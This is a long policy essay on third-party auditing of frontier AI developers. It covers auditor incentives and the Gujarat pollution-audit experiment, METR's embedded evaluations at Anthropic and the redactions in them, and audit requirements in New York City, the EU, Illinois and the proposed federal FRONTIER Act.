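More auditors will not be enough if they examine the wrong things. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, published two analyses of plans for outside assessment of AI. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* reviews the plans and refers to eight factors that effective assessment requires. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

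To find the important risks, assessors need valid tests, which CDT calls notoriously difficult to build, and some idea of how people will use or misuse the system. The rules also have to cover more than catastrophes if they are to include the harms that affect people most. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) notes CDT's concern that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. For example, accrediting an auditor for weapons tests would not show whether the auditor can detect discrimination in hiring.

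To protect the public, the system has to resist capture, in which an industry gains control of the bodies meant to check it. CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competitors. A costly audit could have that effect if small developers had to meet the same requirements as large ones.

Somebody must also be able to act on the results. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both analyses and once worked on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

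### Private auditors or a public agency?

Supporters of private auditors argue that governments lack the necessary skills and speed. The Washington Examiner article argues against simply giving CAISI more money to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet and a licensed market would attract investment and talent to develop them. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors, including nonprofits, because they don't want to rely entirely on the government's technical capacity.

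Private auditors may end up making decisions that belong to the public, such as how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this a democratic deficit. They also describe a technical deficit, because legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. They propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services AI companies must buy. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the customers, but the proposal does address both deficits.

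The case for a public agency is strongest where a mistake could be catastrophic. An agency can use classified information about weapons that a private firm may never see, and it doesn't lose income when it fails a model. But it depends on politicians, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode the work of independent federal agencies. The paper proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies.

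Dividing the work between public and private auditors seems better than giving it all to one or the other. Accredited private firms could audit products like the shop's assistant, because there are far too many for an agency to audit and most mistakes are small enough to correct. For frontier developers, a government institute could test for weapons-related abilities while private firms and nonprofits examined the rest of the company. A public body would set the criteria and inspect the private auditors' work.

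This arrangement still depends on the public body overseeing auditors properly. The PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly a change of government can weaken an overseer. Private auditors might then face little scrutiny, while their certificates would look as official as before. Published inspection reports would at least give outsiders a chance to notice the weaker oversight, just as they let outsiders see the Big Four's sudden improvement.

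## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls the report

A licensed auditor who follows every published standard still has to win clients. A retailer, for example, chooses who audits its AI shop assistant, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. If the contract also lets the retailer block publication, customers may see only the reports it likes.

### When a soft report pays

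In this invented example, an auditor finds a serious fault at a large AI developer and can either report it plainly or play it down. Reporting it plainly carries a 60% chance of losing the client and $10 million in future fees. Playing it down keeps the client but carries a 5% chance of being caught and facing a $20 million penalty.

expected cost of a harsh report = 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million

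expected cost of a soft report = 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

The soft report is $5 million cheaper. Re-checks by an overseer would raise the chance of detection, and if that chance rose above 6/20, or 30%, the honest report would be cheaper.

The overseer could instead leave the chance of detection at 5% and raise the penalty above $120 million, but a small auditing firm could never pay that much. Protecting the auditor's position also works. If a harsh report brought less than a 10% chance of losing the client, the auditor's expected loss from it would be less than $1 million, and softening the report would not pay even with the original penalty and chance of detection.

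Because the developer can choose among firms, lenient auditors will tend to get more of the work. This can happen even though few auditors deliberately weigh reporting a fault against losing business, and some would report it regardless. An auditor can also soften a report without lying, by picking an easier test, leaving a troublesome product out of the scope, or writing "area for improvement" where "failure" would be more accurate.

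### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether different incentives would make these reports more accurate.

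The existing system had safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

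The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Of these, 240 kept the old system. The other 233, selected at random, got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
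4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the results did not affect anyone's pay. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a plant that seemed to comply by a wide margin would have looked suspicious.

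Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with the pollution limit, a fall of about 80%. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

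Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better set of auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, including a fee nearly double the old average, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue, plausibly, that the changes depended on each other, though the experiment did not test this. They reason that if plants had still chosen their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the re-checks.

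### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems is the most relevant to AI, where developers usually choose their own evaluators. It implies that even a competent auditor may report less truthfully when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results, so accurate audits of AI developers might change little if nobody acted on them.

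Gujarat's re-checks are harder to copy. A second team there could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare the number with a legal limit. A second auditor could also re-mark the shop assistant's conversations. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a frontier developer's safety case is adequate. And if an auditor chose an easy test to soften the report, repeating the test would give the same favourable result.

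An auditor who does fewer audits is also less likely to be re-checked. With a 20% re-check rate, an auditor who falsified readings on five visits would have about a 67% chance of at least one re-check. An auditor who writes a single report on a single frontier developer would have only a 20% chance, which is below the 30% needed in the invented example. An overseer could solve this by re-checking every frontier audit, because there would be few of them.

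Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. The Gujarat system would therefore suit shops' chatbots better than frontier models. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

### Enron and the choice of remedies

An auditor may also want to protect income from other work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting, so an unwelcome audit opinion put both at risk. Enron collapsed in 2001 after misleading investors about its finances, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies. Congress then restricted the services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The consulting fees may not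 have been decisive, since the audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep the client. In AI, a firm that audited filters it had designed for a developer would also be judging its own work.

Reformers have proposed several ways to make auditors less dependent.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor | The auditee's power to pick a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one | The body needs enough qualified auditors, and its own independence |
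| Companies pay into a common fund | The link between one company's goodwill and the auditor's income | Companies may lobby over the size and rules of the fund |
| Auditors rotate after a few years | Long relationships | The auditor still needs new clients, and the replacement has to learn the business again |
| Staff wait before moving between auditor and auditee (a cooling-off period) | The hope of a job as a reward | Friendships, and an even smaller supply of staff |
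| Auditors disclose their financial ties | Readers' ignorance of the conflict | The conflict itself |
| Auditors refuse payment | Dependence on fees | Dependence on donors and on the auditee's permission |

The evidence is strongest for assigning auditors and paying them centrally, because both were part of the Gujarat package. It is weaker for rotating auditors. Gujarat's three-year limit was in force when 29% of audits contained false reports of compliance, although the figure might have been higher without it. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory auditor rotation in the United States, but Congress did not adopt it.

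Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for staff who move in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want other payment models explored urgently. Disclosure would cost the least and could start at once, but readers who learn that an auditor depends on its client still can't know how far to discount the report.

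### An auditor that takes no fees

METR does not accept compensation for its work, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. However, AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, and METR uses these models for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

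This policy removes the $10 million from the invented example, but METR still needs a company's permission to study its secrets. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes a warning from METR that METR's willingness to criticise a company's redactions could affect its future access. Job offers can also create a conflict of interest. One member of the team that recently assessed Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

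In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

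METR's publications, however, are some evidence that an auditor can criticize a developer without losing access. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year. It is harder to know what would happen after a finding that threatened an important release.

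### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors bank regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

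The evaluators may publish their findings, but Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei said the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, objects to both parts of the plan. He told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But the same auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when their incentives changed, so such ties may not be the whole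 problem.

Yet auditors can hardly keep their distance from staff and still get the access to people that Chiodo considers essential. One compromise would be to keep the same auditing organisation but regularly replace the individuals it embeds. Friendships would have less time to form, and newcomers could learn from their predecessors' notes.

Chiodo says that a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact the report has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, because a thief could learn from an unredacted report how to steal a model. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical, and this objection is harder to answer. Amodei's rule against suppressing unfavourable findings does not fully address it, because a passage can be both proprietary and embarrassing, and Anthropic decides which description applies.

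Anthropic replied to some of these concerns in October, without naming Chiodo and Edwards. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that it could not publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The comparison with banks remains weak because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

### What Anthropic redacted

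METR has already worked at Anthropic under different publication terms. When METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company could veto publication or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic did neither, and that METR changed none of its conclusions after seeing the company's comments. Without that statement, readers would not know whether Anthropic had used its powers.

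For a larger study, METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic could also decline requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR reached no conclusion on that question.

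METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

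Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had nearly tripled or that it had hardly changed.

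METR's conclusion also relied on evidence that readers cannot see. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

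That reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research could help a competitor do the same, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a reply from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, whereas a year earlier it had judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance (METR, 2025).

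It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. Rapid progress might alarm regulators, but it could also attract investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. The redactions may therefore have had nothing to do with making the conclusion look better. Readers still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because the field has no agreed methods. Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature while nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She also argued that the evidence should be open for others to examine.

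METR's second November report shows what outsiders can learn from private access. In its public risk report in August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said that its research had sped up significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

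No outsider could have made that comparison from the public report alone. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Someone other than the company could see the full text. Brundage and colleagues would publish a redacted version but send the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the complete version. An independent reviewer could also rule on each disputed redaction. Any of these would let a second reader check METR's reasoning without giving competitors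 the details.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also influence a report by affecting what its employees feel able to tell an evaluator. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

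The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with them. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

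The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A company can tell its staff to work with an evaluator but forbid them to share certain information, while an employee may believe the evaluator was entitled to it. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, an engineer who does not know which conversations could get her fired will probably say less in her next interview with an evaluator.

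Companies could help staff speak freely to auditors by agreeing in writing, before the work begins, what staff may tell them and who decides unclear cases. Auditors could also interview staff without their managers and keep their names out of the notes that the company sees. Without these protections, an auditor cannot tell whether an engineer who reports no concerns has none or is afraid to raise them.

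## What audit laws require and what mandatory audits have produced

New York City and the European Union required outside audits of algorithms before any government required them for language model developers. The results of those earlier requirements are the best available guide to what the newer laws might achieve.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs or promotions and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

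The auditor calculates what share of candidates the tool selects in each sex, racial and ethnic category, and in each combination, such as Hispanic women. The impact ratio compares each share with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose an employer's tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The selection rates are 20% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.5. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate might cite it in a lawsuit.

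An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a problem, as in this invented example:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Second employer | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 110 of 300 | 130 of 300 | 0.85 |

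A candidate who read the pooled audit would not learn that the first employer's tool selects men twice as often as women. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks the most qualified people, and the law does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the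 law does not apply.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

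For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts and practitioners working under the law and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The publicity that lawmakers had relied on to discourage biased tools did not stop employers from using them.

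### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has stronger rules. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result.

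The auditor checks each of the company's duties under the Act, such as handling complaints, explaining how it recommends content and assessing risks to elections or children. The auditor then gives an opinion, which is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The company must publish the audit report, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

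The first reports, on 19 services, appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. The auditors generally found that the platforms met most of their duties but failed some. One failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so most platforms received a negative opinion. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall opinion how serious the problems are and have to check the findings for each duty.

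Solarova and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how a selection of the audit reports handled three duties that depend on algorithms: the limits on profiling children for advertising, the limits on advertising that uses sensitive data, and the duty to explain recommendations. They found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. For example, an auditor could open accounts that appear to belong to 15-year-olds and check whether the advertisements follow their interests, instead of reading the company's description of its advertising system.

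The criteria are also a difficulty, because the Act requires companies to assess risks "diligently" but nobody has set a numerical standard for what that means. Under the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, the company gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but starts from the company's interpretation of the law.

How much the audits have changed is unclear. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failings in its public database of advertisements, but the audits did not prompt that investigation, which the Commission opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared.

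### What carries over to language models

New York's experience suggests that a law should make it easy to see whom it covers. Illinois's new law on AI developers partly does this. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The law applies to companies above set levels of revenue and computing power, which leaves less room for interpretation than the phrase "substantially assists" in New York's law. Outsiders may still be unable to check a developer's computing power, which developers often keep secret.

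An enforcer also has to look for violations without waiting for complaints. A job applicant rarely knows that software rejected her, and someone harmed with a language model's help is even less likely to know that its developer skipped a safety test. The gap between one case and 17 at the same 32 companies shows how much a passive enforcer can miss.

The European audits suggest that auditors need to test a system's behavior as well as read documents about it. This applies at least as strongly to language models, because an auditor who reads the description of a safety filter does not learn how often the filter fails.

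The impact ratio is useful only for some applications. If an employer has a language model rank CVs, Local Law 144 may apply and the ratio can be calculated as before. The ratio has no obvious equivalent for the retailer's shop assistant, which writes free text and makes no single decision an auditor could count.

### The newer rules compared

Illinois has followed California and New York in requiring developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois also requires an audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

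In the table, "large developers" are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Rule | Who must comply | Outside check and its criteria | Who may do it | Access | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (in force January 2027, audits from January 2028) | Large developers | Yearly audit of compliance with the law's framework and disclosure duties | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
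| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Mainly large developers | No audit; they disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not specified | Not specified | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force January 2027) | Mainly large developers | No audit; disclosure duties similar to California's | Not specified | Not specified | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
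| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | AI auditors | No duty to have an audit; working groups will write standards | Auditors on a state register | Depends on the future standards | Depends on the future standards | Unregistered auditors may not offer or perform AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 (enacted 2026) | Nobody yet | A state commission is studying licences for auditors | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | None |
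| EU AI Act and code of practice (duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | The Act requires model evaluation; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Qualified, independent evaluators | Enough for a rigorous evaluation | Full report to the EU AI Office; public summary where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

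The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages before publication, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in their copy, so officials may be unable to check whether a redaction hides an embarrassing finding.

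In Mökander and colleagues' terms, the Illinois audit is a governance audit, because the auditor examines whether the company followed its procedures and does not have to test a model. The European code is closer to a model audit, because outside evaluators test the model for specific risks. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that does not sign can try to show compliance with the Act in another way. Signers can skip the outside evaluation if their model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the scarcity may also mean that developers use it often.

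California's newest laws regulate auditors but don't yet require anyone to hire one. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up voluntary certification and given participating companies some legal protection, but it stalled in 2025, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. In June 2026 its sponsor agreed to coordinate it with AB 1405, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). SB 813 now directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards, while AB 1405 creates the register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

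Settling the standards first helps because an Illinois auditor will otherwise have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not yet exist for frontier developers. But until another law requires companies to hire them, California's registered auditors will depend on those that want an audit or whose customers demand one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

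The accord itself set no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
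| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to check, and each company will write its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for work that takes years.

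Desai points out that the accord does not define independence, so a developer could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls and agree on a narrow scope for the audit.

The pledge could still be useful. Six large contracts would give auditors experience and income, and a company that publicly promised an audit would be embarrassed to cancel it. If the companies publish the contracts, or at least the scope of each audit and the access they grant, outsiders could judge how serious the audits are.

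### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would go further than any of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would set two levels of outside review, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

A large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. This is much like the audit in Illinois, except that a federal official would set minimum requirements for the framework.

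A very large developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows them. It would report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the report first. The government could ask for an unredacted copy and overrule excessive redactions.

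The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have a week to give its opinion of that plan. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and that ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

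The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but no auditor has an established method for judging this. An IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, and this is as much a public decision as a technical one.

The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, but it removes one reason for an IVO to be careful. The main remaining check is that the government could revoke an IVO's licence, for example if it failed to follow its approved plan.

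OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. In statements that Capitol Releases collected, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now praised the sponsors for listening to critics. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

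Most of the opposition is to that national standard, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. The standard is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the fact that the bill, unlike the Illinois law, gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An earlier draft from June drew similar criticism. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a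 federal ceiling".

The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) as of early September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Recurring weak points

**The company writes the criteria.** Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release the same dangerous model, an auditor who checks each company against its own framework must report that the first broke its promise but may be able to pass the second. A management certificate has the same weakness when it sets no maximum error rate.

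The Illinois law may encourage vague promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines its risk thresholds, but the law sets none of those thresholds. A developer that expects to miss a target can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Journalists and competitors could at least see the change.

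**The scope is narrow.** Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that contributed to one serious injury in each of 1,000 separate incidents would fall outside the definition. So would discrimination in hiring and almost anything the retailer's assistant could do, so the law would not require an audit of that assistant even if it misled every customer.

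Thresholds for computing power create another gap. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so training a dangerous model may eventually take fewer than 10^26 calculations. These gains are a reason to lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider them when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it, which would exclude more models.

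**Laws often define auditor independence loosely.** Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law does not mention consulting work or staff who move between the two, and it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest. The Digital Services Act is more specific about non-audit services and long auditor-client relationships. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but leaves most of the details to later regulations.

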